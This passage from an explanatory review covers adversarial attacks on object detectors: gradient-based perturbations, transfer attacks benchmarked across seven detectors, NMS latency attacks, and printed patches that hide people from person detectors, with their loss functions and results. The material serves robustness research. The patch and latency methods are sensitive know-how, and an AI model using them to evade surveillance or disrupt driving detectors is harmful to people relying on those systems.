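# Adversarial robustness of object detectors and the detection of camouflaged objects

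## How a real-time detector works and the three kinds of input that defeat it

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds and labels the objects in an image. For each object, it returns a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. This is harder than image classification, which assigns one label to the whole image. Cars, drones, surveillance cameras and farm machines run detectors on live video, so speed matters almost as much as accuracy. The best-known family of fast detectors is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which dates from 2015. Several research groups and companies have since extended it. The company Ultralytics released its newest version, YOLO26, in January 2026 and has announced YOLO27 without a launch date.

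Object detectors make mistakes on ordinary photographs, but three kinds of input make them miss objects far more reliably. Someone with access to an image file can change its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the detector misses a car in plain view. A printed pattern on a shirt can hide the wearer from a detector but not from people nearby. An animal whose coat matches the ground may also escape detection. Research on the first two, which use patterns computed to fool a detector, is called adversarial robustness. Research on objects that blend into their surroundings is called camouflaged object detection.

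### From pixels to boxes

When a square photograph of a street, scaled to 640 by 640 pixels, enters YOLO26, it first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers. These layers slide small filters over the image to produce features, which are grids of numbers in which each cell describes one part of the picture. The early grids are fine and respond to edges and textures, while the later ones are coarse and each cell draws on a wider area. Developers usually start a backbone from weights trained on image classification, but Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained the models in *Ultralytics YOLO26* on Objects365, a large detection dataset.

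A middle part, the neck, then merges coarse grids with fine ones, so that a cell in a fine grid also carries some of the wider context. The neck outputs three grids with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart, which gives 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 8,400 in all. The detector finds small objects mostly with the finest grid and large ones mostly with the coarsest.

The detection head turns each of those 8,400 cells into a candidate consisting of four numbers for a box and one score for each class. A model trained on 80 classes therefore produces 84 numbers per candidate. Nearly all of these numbers describe nothing of interest, so two filters reduce the candidates to a usable list. The confidence threshold, 0.25 by default in Ultralytics, discards each candidate whose best class score is too low. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box,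 deleting every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeating with the remaining boxes. Ultralytics returns at most 300 detections by default.

The duplicates are a product of training. To decide which candidates should learn to report a given object, YOLO training commonly uses a matching score, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *YOLOv10*, write as

m = s · p^α · IoU^β

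Here p is the candidate's current score for the correct class, IoU measures how well its box overlaps the true box, and s is 1 if the cell's centre lies inside the true box and 0 if it does not. The exponents α and β set the balance between classification and box overlap (0.5 and 6 in YOLOv8, so overlap weighs heavily). In YOLO26 the ten best candidates for each object are all trained to detect it. This speeds up learning, but at run time several neighbouring cells detect the same pedestrian, and a further step has to remove the duplicates. Because of the factor s, an object smaller than the spacing of the cells may also be left out of training, since if it contains no cell centre, no candidate learns from it. Jocher and colleagues address this by treating any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long while selecting candidates.

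Wang and colleagues removed the need for NMS by training two heads on the same backbone, one with many candidates per object and one with a single candidate, and keeping only the single-candidate head after training. YOLO26 also has both heads. Jocher and colleagues describe the NMS-free head as the default, but the current software has gone back to the many-candidate head, which needs NMS, because Ultralytics says it is slightly more accurate. Users can switch heads with one setting, so a robustness result for YOLO26 is incomplete unless the testers say which head they ran. Dropping NMS does not guarantee a faster system. In a GPU test on aquaculture images, *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026) found that YOLO26 had the shortest post-processing time of the versions compared but the longest total time per image.

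Older versions such as YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 also predicted a separate objectness score, an estimate of whether a box contains any object at all, and multiplied it into the confidence score. YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26 have dropped it and output only the four box numbers and the class scores. Many published attacks target objectness, so they need a different target on the newer models.

YOLO is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and labels in a single pass. Faster R-CNN, the standard two-stage detector, first runs a small network that proposes regions likely to contain something, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. The extra stage takes time but has traditionally improved accuracy. Both designs often start from anchor boxes, preset shapes that the network refines, although YOLO versions since YOLOv8 mostly don't use them.

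DETR, the original transformer detector, starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called queries. Each query gathers information from the whole image and returns one object or "nothing here". During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one query, so the model learns not to report the same object twice and needs no NMS. DINO, a descendant of DETR (unrelated to the self-supervised image model of the same name), improves how the queries are initialized and trained. RT-DETR is a version fast enough for video. Its decoder has 300 queries, according to Ultralytics, so it can return at most 300 objects.

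### Overlap, thresholds and average precision

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Suppose two candidate boxes in the street photograph mark the same pedestrian. Box A is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, with a confidence score of 0.80. Box B is the same size, lies 20 pixels further right and has a score of 0.60. They overlap in a strip 80 pixels wide and 200 high, or 16,000 square pixels, and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000 square pixels. Their IoU is 16,000 / 24,000, or about 0.67. This exceeds the default NMS limit of 0.5, so NMS keeps A and deletes B, and the detector reports one pedestrian.

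If a disturbance lowers A's score to 0.20, A falls below the threshold of 0.25 and drops out. No higher-scoring candidate then suppresses B, so B survives NMS and the detector still reports the pedestrian, 20 pixels off. The detector misses the pedestrian only if B and every other candidate on that pedestrian also fall below 0.25, so hiding an object from a detector with NMS requires suppressing every candidate on that object.

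An attacker can manipulate the boxes as well as the scores. If A and B shrink to half their width and height around their own centres, with their scores unchanged, the shared area becomes 30 × 100 = 3,000 and the joint area 7,000, so the IoU drops to 0.43. NMS then keeps both boxes, and the detector reports one pedestrian as two. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Daedalus that works this way, compressing the boxes until they stop overlapping and filling the output with false detections.

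Evaluators also use IoU to score detectors. They count a box as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the true box reaches a chosen level; a second box on the same object counts as an error. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold falls. In a test with two pedestrians, a detector might return a correct box with confidence 0.9, a lamp post labelled "person" at 0.7 and another correct box at 0.6. Precision is 1 for the first half of the recall axis and 2/3 for the second, so the AP is about 0.83.

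Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. For AP50, a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The stricter measure now usually reported averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Ultralytics reports that the five sizes of YOLO26 score from 40.9 to 57.5 out of 100 on this stricter measure with NMS, and from 40.1 to 56.9 without it. Some papers use these terms differently. For example, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses AP for the average over classes at one IoU threshold and mAP for the average over thresholds.

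AP depends only on the order of the scores, so an attack can lower all of them without changing it. Dividing all three scores in the lamp-post example by four leaves the AP at 0.83, provided that the evaluator counts even very low-scoring boxes, but a camera running at a threshold of 0.25 would then report nothing. Many studies therefore give an attack success rate, the share of images or objects on which the attack achieved its aim, alongside or instead of the fall in mAP. Two success rates are seldom comparable, because each study sets its own aim and threshold.

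These tests often use three general datasets. COCO contains everyday scenes with objects of 80 classes and is the usual benchmark for detectors. PASCAL VOC is older and smaller, with 20 classes. INRIA Person contains photographs of people, mostly standing or walking, and is often used to test patterns meant to hide a person. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some studies use a full dataset, others use a subset, and others use private images, which is another reason to distrust comparisons across papers.

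### Perturbations, patches and camouflage

An adversarial perturbation slightly changes all or part of an image. The attacker looks for a change δ that maximizes the detector's error on the altered image x + δ. The only limit is that no pixel may change by more than a budget ε. With a budget of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of brightness 120 may take any value from 112 to 128. The attacker must be able to alter the digital image between the camera and the detector.

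An adversarial patch has nearly the opposite limits. The attacker can use any colours inside one region but can't change anything outside it. The patch is limited in area and, if it has to work in front of a camera, to what a printer can reproduce and the lens can resolve. Winter and colleagues list a patch that hides objects it does not overlap. An adversarial texture extends the idea over most of an object's surface, such as a jacket or the bodywork of a car. These groups overlap somewhat, since some attacks alter only a thin line of pixels along an object's outline and some patches are faint enough to escape notice.

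A camouflaged object resembles what lies behind it, as a moth does on bark. Camouflage involves no change to the image, no computation, and no knowledge of the detector or even of its existence. It depends on the match between surface and surroundings, so a white hare that disappears on snow is conspicuous on grass.

A jacket printed with a woodland pattern hides its wearer by resembling woodland, and it works on human eyes too. An adversarial texture, which someone has optimised against a detector's output, can work even if the jacket is garish and the wearer stands against a bare wall. Some researchers blur this distinction by calling adversarial textures "camouflage", as in Universal Physical Camouflage, an attack on person detectors. The causes differ, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, a defence that searches an image for suspicious, high-contrast regions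 is unlikely to flag a moth that blends into tree bark.

### Ways to fail, and what an attacker knows

An attack can make a classifier fail only by changing its label, but it can make a detector fail in several ways. The surveys by Winter and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues sort attacks by much the same list of errors. The detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or give an object the wrong label, which may be any wrong label or one the attacker has picked (a targeted attack). It can also keep the right label but shift the box, which might matter little to a system that counts cars but a great deal to one that brakes for them. Many attacks aim at no particular error and produce a mixture.

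Slower output differs from the other failures because the delay itself does the damage. The PhantomSponges attack adds so many non-existent objects that NMS, which compares boxes with one another, slows down. YOLO26's NMS-free head has no such step to overload, though it can still report objects that do not exist. Winter and colleagues argue that a single accuracy figure hides these distinctions, and they measure location and label errors separately.

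How much harm an attacker can do depends heavily on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have the complete model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects each score. This is the worst case for the defender, and it is realistic because anyone can download the standard YOLO weights. In a black-box attack, they cannot see inside the model. They may be able to send it images and study its outputs, or they may compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. An attack that works on both is said to transfer, and attackers often try to make this more likely by computing one pattern against several substitutes together. In a grey-box attack, they know only part of the model, such as the architecture but not the weights.

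The attacker's knowledge of the scene also matters. Most digital attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker must already have the image. Someone who prints a patch to wear later needs a universal pattern, which works on images that haven't been taken yet but is generally weaker.

An adaptive attack is computed with full knowledge of both the detector and its defence. Suppose an engineer adds a filter that cleans each image before the detector receives it. An attack computed with full access to the detector but no knowledge of the filter may fail completely, making the defence look excellent. An adaptive attacker includes the filter in the calculation and searches for a pattern that still works after cleaning. Attacks designed for the undefended detector, however strong, are therefore a much easier test of a defence than adaptive attacks.

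## Small changes spread over the whole image

An attacker who has the complete model can compute a perturbation with almost the same procedure used to train the model. During training, a program runs the detector on an image, compares the output with the true boxes and labels, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels, usually to increase the loss.

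### The loss and the gradient step

In a detector such as YOLOv3, the loss has three parts, one each for class labels, boxes and objectness scores:

L = L_cls + L_loc + L_obj

Winter and colleagues give a common form of each:

L_cls = −Σ log p

L_loc = Σ h(b − b̂)

L_obj = −Σ [y · log o + (1 − y) · log(1 − o)]

The probability the detector gives an object's true class is p. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the object's contribution to the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30. The error in one of the four numbers that define a box is b − b̂. The function h(z) equals z²/2 for errors smaller than 1 and |z| − 1/2 for larger ones, which keeps one badly placed box from dominating the sum. A candidate's objectness score is o, and y is 1 if the candidate belongs to a true object and 0 otherwise. L_cls and L_loc cover only the candidates matched to true objects, while L_obj covers every candidate, including the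 thousands on empty background.

The usual way to compute a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step on the altered image x′:

x′ ← Π [x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′))]

For each colour value of each pixel, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to the nearest allowed value. With α = 2 and ε = 8, a value of 120 can reach 128 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, and each step moves nearly all of them in a direction that raises the loss.

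Attackers choose the kind of failure by choosing a part of the loss and the answer against which to compute it. *TOG* (2020) introduced a family of attacks on this principle (the name stands for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient"). Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, set out its four versions:

| Intended failure | What each step does |
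|---|---|
| Any error | Raises the whole loss, computed for the true objects |
| Missed objects | Lowers L_obj, computed as if the image were empty |
| Invented objects | Raises L_obj, computed as if the image were empty |
| Wrong labels | Lowers the whole loss, computed for the true boxes with the attacker's labels |

When an image is treated as empty, L_obj is small if every objectness score is close to 0. An attacker can therefore erase detections by lowering L_obj, or push background candidates over the confidence threshold by raising it. On YOLO versions without an objectness score, hiding objects requires lowering every candidate's highest class score instead.

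### Near-total failure on a known model

One of the first attacks on detectors, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), used class scores alone. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, designed it for two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which classify a set of proposed regions. DAG picks a wrong label at random for each region and lowers the sum, over all regions, of

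f(true label) − f(wrong label)

where f is the raw class score. After each round it sets aside the regions that the detector already mislabels and works on the rest. It stops when none remain, or after 150 rounds.

The altered image leads the detector to propose new regions, which it may still label correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked far more regions than the detector would normally keep. They raised the overlap limit for deleting duplicate proposals from an IoU of 0.7 to 0.9, which left about 3,000 regions per image instead of 300. Almost any new region then lay within a few pixels of one already under attack.

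DAG cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 72.1 to 3.4. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, mAP was 72.0. Shuffling doesn't change the amount of noise, so the damage came from its pattern.

TOG also works on one-stage detectors, because it needs only the training loss. Chow and colleagues ran it for ten steps with a budget of about 8 out of 255. On PASCAL VOC, the untargeted version lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 83.4 to 0.6, that of the one-stage detector SSD from 76.1 to 0.9, and Faster R-CNN's from 67.4 to 2.6. DAG lowered the same Faster R-CNN's mAP to 3.6 but took 8.0 seconds per image, including detection, compared with 1.7 for TOG.

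Scores fall this close to zero only when the perturbation is computed on the model being attacked. Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with a small backbone, ZFNet, and tried them on other detectors. A copy with the same architecture and more training data fell from 61.1 to 22.2 mAP, but a Faster R-CNN with a VGG backbone fell only from 69.1 to 66.0. TOG perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN lowered SSD's score only from 76.1 to 75.8, although both models used the VGG16 backbone. Just resizing the attacked images also weakened the attack. When Chow and colleagues shrank them from 416 by 416 pixels to 352 by 352, YOLOv3's score rose from 0.6 to 25.3.

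Winter and colleagues ran a still narrower test, using TOG to attack two implementations of YOLOv3. The implementation that accompanies TOG fell from 78.7 to 1.9 mAP, while the one in MMDetection, a widely used library of detectors, fell only from 75.8 to 59.5. With the version of TOG meant to hide objects, the scores were 17.2 and 66.9, respectively. An attacker who knows only that a camera runs YOLOv3 therefore can't expect results close to the published white-box figures, and Winter and colleagues left TOG out of their main benchmark for this reason.

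### Reaching detectors the attacker cannot inspect

Xie and colleagues had already partly overcome weak transfer by adding together perturbations computed on two different backbones. They tested the sum on R-FCN, a detector not used to compute either perturbation. The sum lowered R-FCN's mAP from 78.1 to 67.3, whereas the two perturbations used separately lowered it to 74.7 and 72.8. Later attacks build on this by optimising one perturbation at once against several known models, called surrogates.

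*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) combined this with an attack on the rest of the scene. Its method, CAA, is designed to replace one object's label with a chosen one. To make a detector label a bird as a table, CAA may also make it label a second bird as a chair and detect another chair where there is none, because chairs often appear beside tables in photographs. CAA starts without these helper objects and adds them one at a time, using up to six queries to the target detector to check whether the attack has worked.

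With Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and a stated budget of 10, CAA succeeded against DETR in 20.2% of attempts on PASCAL VOC. Attacks that changed only the victim object succeeded in 9.6%. Also giving the neighbouring objects random labels raised this to 17.4%, so most of the gain came from attacking the neighbours and only a little from choosing plausible labels for them. On COCO, random labels sometimes did as well as plausible ones, or slightly better.

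An ensemble also has a problem of scale, because detectors have different loss functions. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, found that the loss of YOLOv3 was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN in a targeted attack. If the attacker simply adds the two, nearly every step serves to fool YOLOv3. Their attack, EBAD, gives each of the N surrogates the weight

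α_i = (L_1 + … + L_N) / (N · L_i)

With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, so each model contributes 30.5 to the total. EBAD then tests the perturbation on the target, changes one weight at a time, and keeps the changes that bring the target closer to the wrong answer.

At a budget of 10, the unweighted sum fooled YOLOv3 on 91.5% of images but Faster R-CNN on only 27.9%. It fooled RetinaNet on 11.6% and DETR on 5.6%, two detectors outside the ensemble. Balancing the weights raised the rates for RetinaNet and DETR to 30.9% and 12.2%, and adjusting the weights with at most five queries raised them to 53.2% and 29.0%. The adjustment needs more than the target's published labels. Winter and colleagues point out that EBAD uses the value of the target's loss, and they class it as a grey-box attack.

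Attacks on the final output have to cope with heads that differ greatly from one detector to another. Backbones are more alike, and many detectors use the same one. In 2024 Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, therefore ignored boxes and labels and attacked the backbone's features. Their method, OSFD, maximises

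Σ (F(T(x′)) − k · F(x))²

where F(x) are the features of the clean image, k is 3, and T rotates the altered image by up to 7 degrees or resizes it, then blurs it.

The factor k and the transformation T together make OSFD weaken the features on an object and strengthen those around it. If a feature on the object has the value 10, its reference value is 30, and the attack moves the feature further from 30 by lowering it. Just beside the object, the reference is close to 0. Rotation or resizing spills some of the object's response into this area, giving a value of perhaps 4, which the attack moves further from 0 by raising it. Detectors tend to lose the original box, and many report several false ones nearby.

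Ding and colleagues tested OSFD with 200 steps and a budget of 5, and scored eight detectors with the strict mAP that averages over IoU thresholds. Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN cut DETR's mAP from 62.3 to 0.4 and left the seven other detectors with an average of 3.9. TOG, which they strengthened with two standard techniques for improving transfer, left an average of 13.0. Without rotation, resizing and blurring, OSFD left an average of 19.5, which is worse than the strengthened TOG, so its loss function alone doesn't explain its success.

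Ding and colleagues' results also complicate the earlier finding that sharing a backbone does little to help an attack transfer. When they computed attacks on VFNet, even TOG cut the score of DETR, which has the same ResNet-50 backbone, to 4.6. The most likely reason for the difference is that Chow and colleagues took ten steps on a fixed image, which can exploit details peculiar to one model, while Ding and colleagues took 200 steps and kept transforming the image.

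### Four attacks on the same seven detectors

Because these studies used different images, budgets and definitions of success, their figures do not show which attack is strongest. In February 2026 Winter and colleagues tested CAA, EBAD, OSFD and Phantom Sponges (which floods a detector with false boxes) under the same conditions. They took seven COCO-trained detectors from MMDetection and tested them on PASCAL VOC 2007, counting a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. They computed the attacks on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and a version of Mask R-CNN (a two-stage detector that also outlines objects). They used the other four, DETR, DINO, YOLOX and FCOS (an anchor-free one-stage detector), only as targets.

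The table shows what percentage of its clean mAP each detector lost. CAA used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, and the EBAD column shows results for the attack refined on YOLOv3. Both attacks used ε = 30. In the backbone column, Swin is a family of transformers, and the other backbones are convolutional.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
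|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
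| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

CAA and EBAD badly degrade their surrogates but have much less effect on YOLOX, Mask R-CNN and DINO. EBAD was at a disadvantage because Winter and colleagues let it query only a surrogate, not the final target. Of the four attacks, only OSFD severely degrades most detectors regardless of which surrogate it uses.

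Winter and colleagues added two measures to separate errors in locating objects from errors in labelling them. APloc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a dog labelled "cat" still counts as found. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of all true objects that the detector finds and labels correctly. EBAD computed on YOLOv3 reduced that detector's APloc by 19.5% and its CSR by 51.0%, so the detector still found most objects but mislabelled many of them. OSFD reduced them by 93.5% and 70.2%. False boxes probably explain the larger drop in APloc, since they lower average precision but don't affect CSR.

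On one NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics card, OSFD took an average of 44 seconds per image, EBAD 17 and CAA 84. None of them could keep up with live video on such hardware, because each computes a new perturbation for every frame.

### Whether transformers resist

Winter and colleagues' results support the claim that modern attacks transfer poorly to DINO, but not their broader conclusion that these attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. OSFD computed on YOLOv3 reduced mAP by 89.5% for DETR, which has a transformer decoder, and by 85.5% for Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone, Swin-T.

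DINO combines a transformer backbone with a transformer decoder, has the largest backbone in the test, and had the highest accuracy on clean images. Any of these differences from the other detectors might account for its resistance. The attack's effect also depended on the surrogate, the detector used to compute it. OSFD reduced DINO's accuracy by 15.4% when computed on Faster R-CNN, which has a convolutional backbone, and by 40.2% when computed on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a smaller version of DINO's. This fits the finding of Ding and colleagues that similar backbones share weaknesses, and suggests that part of DINO's advantage came from the choice of surrogates. A fairer test would give DINO a ResNet-50 backbone, or compute OSFD on another detector with the large Swin backbone.

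Attacks computed directly on transformers do work. Yahn (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, attacked twelve of them with AFOG, which learns where in the image to concentrate the perturbation. When Winter and colleagues tried AFOG on DETR, mAP dropped to 13.2, but it recovered to 66.6 when they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions. DETR is thus quite vulnerable to an attacker who controls the exact pixels it receives, but this perturbation does not survive routine resizing.

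### What the budget leaves out

Researchers usually limit a perturbation by ε so that people will not notice it. Comparing attacks "at the same ε", as many do, is less reliable than it seems, partly because ε does not always mean the same thing. In EBAD, ε limits the total change to any pixel. In CAA, according to Winter and colleagues, it limits only the change at each step, so the total can be larger. They also found that OSFD with ε set to 5 changed some pixels by 7.

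Even a strict limit on the largest change to any pixel doesn't measure visibility, because it doesn't account for how many pixels change or whether the changes form a conspicuous pattern. Chow and colleagues provide an example with TOG and RAP, an attack that disables the region proposals of Faster R-CNN. TOG changed pixels by at most about 8 levels out of 255, compared with about 21 for RAP, but it altered nearly all of the pixels while RAP altered roughly half. The images attacked with TOG were also less similar to the originals, scoring about 0.86 on a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.994 for RAP.

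Winter and colleagues prefer LPIPS, a measure that compares how an image-classification network responds to the original and the altered picture. LPIPS is 0 for identical images, and earlier research found that it matches human judgements better than simple pixel distances. OSFD had the smallest maximum change in their benchmark, 7 levels, but its LPIPS was 0.19, against 0.11 for EBAD at ε = 10. The Euclidean distance between the two images, which combines the changes over all pixels, followed LPIPS more closely than the maximum change did.

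As a rough guide, Winter and colleagues could hardly see perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2, while those above 0.3 left visible marks. They did not test this on a panel of viewers. LPIPS also varied widely between images. CAA at ε = 30 had a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the same setting can be nearly invisible in one photograph and obvious in another. By this measure, CAA was more visible than OSFD, yet it did less damage to most detectors outside its ensemble, so a larger budget alone does not explain OSFD's lead in the table.

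### Attacks on non-maximum suppression

Some perturbations exploit NMS, which runs after the network. ShiftAttack raises the scores of poorly placed boxes until they displace the well-placed ones, so the detector reports objects in the wrong position or misses them. Daedalus instead shrinks the boxes so that NMS has nothing to delete, and computes a new perturbation for each image.

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same weakness to slow the detector down. The researchers first tried an older attack, the "sponge example", which increases a network's computation by activating more of its neurons. This failed on YOLO because most of its activations were already non-zero on ordinary images. The network also does the same number of calculations for every image of a given size. NMS, however, takes more computation when more candidates pass the confidence threshold.

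The count is easy to work out for YOLOv5. At 640 by 640 pixels it has 8,400 cells, as YOLO26 does, but with three anchor boxes each, which makes 25,200 candidates. In the worst case no two boxes overlap enough for a deletion. The algorithm then compares the best box with all the others, sets it aside, compares the next with all that remain, and so on. For n boxes, this makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons:

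- 100 boxes: 4,950 comparisons
- 25,200 boxes: about 317.5 million comparisons

Shapira and colleagues describe the growth as factorial, but the procedure they set out gives this much slower, quadratic growth.

Their loss has three terms. The first raises the scores of candidate boxes below the threshold and ignores those already above it. The second shrinks the boxes, which reduces overlap and makes room for more. The third preserves the detections of real objects, so that the operator takes longer to notice the attack. PGD then finds a single universal perturbation for all images, which an attacker can add to a video stream without further computation.

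On video from a driving dataset, the perturbation raised YOLOv5's time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, and the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 per second. Nearly all of the increase came from NMS, which went from 3 to 40.5 milliseconds. The tests used a modest graphics card, an NVIDIA Quadro T1000. NMS time grows much more slowly than the number of possible comparisons, because graphics cards make many comparisons at once and not every pair needs one. In a related test on still images, the number of candidates rose from 80 to 19,200, which multiplied the possible pairs by about 58,000, but NMS took only 17 times as long.

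The attack also can't cause its greatest delay and stay hidden. The settings that cut the frame rate to 16 didn't preserve detections of real objects, and in the test on still images the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. For a braking system, losing four in five objects would matter more than the delay. With settings that preserved 77% of the detections, about 9,000 candidates reached NMS, which took 13 milliseconds, and total processing time rose by 45%.

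These perturbations also transferred poorly between models. One computed on the small version of YOLOv5 did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, although both then missed at least 90% of the objects they had found before. A perturbation computed on all three models slowed all three, but computing it requires having all three. The side effects are also hard to reproduce. Using the same settings on YOLOv3, Winter and colleagues measured a loss of only 16.0% in mAP and 11.4% in CSR, much less than the missed objects in the original study would suggest.

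The obvious defences are to stop processing a frame after a set time or to let only a fixed number of candidates into NMS. Shapira and colleagues warn that both may help the attacker, since an interrupted frame yields no detections and a cap could exclude real objects. The harm from a cap depends on the candidates' scores. The attack raises the scores of false boxes only just above the threshold, so a cap that keeps the highest-scoring candidates should retain confident detections and lose mainly doubtful ones. An attacker who knew of the cap could raise the false scores further. The limit of 300 detections in Ultralytics' software offers no protection by itself, because it applies after NMS has run. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) instead trains the detector itself to resist latency attacks, with small devices in mind.

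Detectors without NMS, such as DETR and YOLO26 with its NMS-free head, lack the step that this attack targets. This protects only the detector. A program that tracks objects from frame to frame may still slow down if it receives 300 false detections. YOLO26 also has a second head that does need NMS. That head has no anchor boxes, so it produces 8,400 candidates, compared with 25,200 for YOLOv5. This limits the worst case to about 35 million comparisons, a ninth of the figure for YOLOv5.

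## Printed patches, clothing and vehicle textures

A printed pattern has to work in images that haven't been taken yet, whatever its size, angle and brightness in them. Designers therefore compute a single pattern that works well on average across many images and simulated viewing conditions.

### One pattern for many images

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, were the first to hide people from a detector with a printed patch. Their target was YOLOv2, and the patch was a square about 40 centimetres wide that a person held in front of the body. They computed it by minimising

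L = L_obj + β · L_tv + α · L_nps

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image, L_tv measures roughness, L_nps measures how far the colours are from printable ones, and α and β weight the two penalties. In each round, a program pastes the current patch onto every person in a batch of photographs, runs the detector, and changes the patch's pixels in the direction that lowers L.

Before pasting, the program rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees, rescales it, adds noise, and changes its brightness and contrast, all at random. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. If R_θ(I, P) is image I with patch P pasted in under the random transformation θ, the attacker looks for the patch that minimises

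E [score(R_θ(I, P))] + penalties

where E is the average over images and transformations. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so each step estimates it from a small random sample. A patch that works only when it is upright and well lit has a poor average, and the optimisation moves away from it.

The roughness term, called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patches. Fine detail would be lost anyway when the patch is filmed from several metres away. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, add that the term helps when a large patch is shrunk to fit a small figure. Shrinking skips many of the patch's pixels, and the term ties their values to those of their neighbours, so the optimisation adjusts them too.

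L_nps sums each pixel's distance to the nearest colour in a list of printable colours. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) drops this term because its weight is hard to choose and its abrupt changes make optimisation harder. The paper fits a quadratic function that predicts how each digital colour will look once printed, and applies this function to the pattern before every run of the detector.

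Thys and colleagues lower only the highest score in the image at each step. Since a detector misses a person only if every candidate box on that person fails, Wu and colleagues lower all the scores together, using the sum of

max(s + 1, 0)²

over all candidates, where s is a raw score and positive values mean "object". Raw scores of 2, −0.5 and −3 contribute 9, 0.25 and 0. Nearly all the pressure falls on the candidate that still reports a person, and none on the one that is already safely below the threshold.

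### A new target for detectors without objectness

Thys and colleagues compared patches optimized for three different objectives by measuring the share of people that YOLOv2 still detected. The detector found 87% of people covered with random noise. It found 26% when the patch was designed to lower objectness, 39% when it was designed to lower the product of objectness and class score, and 78% when it was designed to lower the class score alone. Attacking the class score tended to change the label without removing the box. One patch whose objective included the class score looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

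Newer YOLO versions have no objectness score to attack, but they may still be vulnerable through their class scores. In YOLOv2, the class scores compete, so lowering the score for "person" has to raise the score for some other class. Later versions score each class independently, so the score for "person" can fall without another rising.

Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, set out the targets for several generations of detector. For YOLOv7 they lowered the highest objectness score, and for YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and RT-DETR the highest class score. YOLOv10 has two heads, so they added the highest score from each:

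L = max(scores of the many-candidate head) + max(scores of the single-candidate head)

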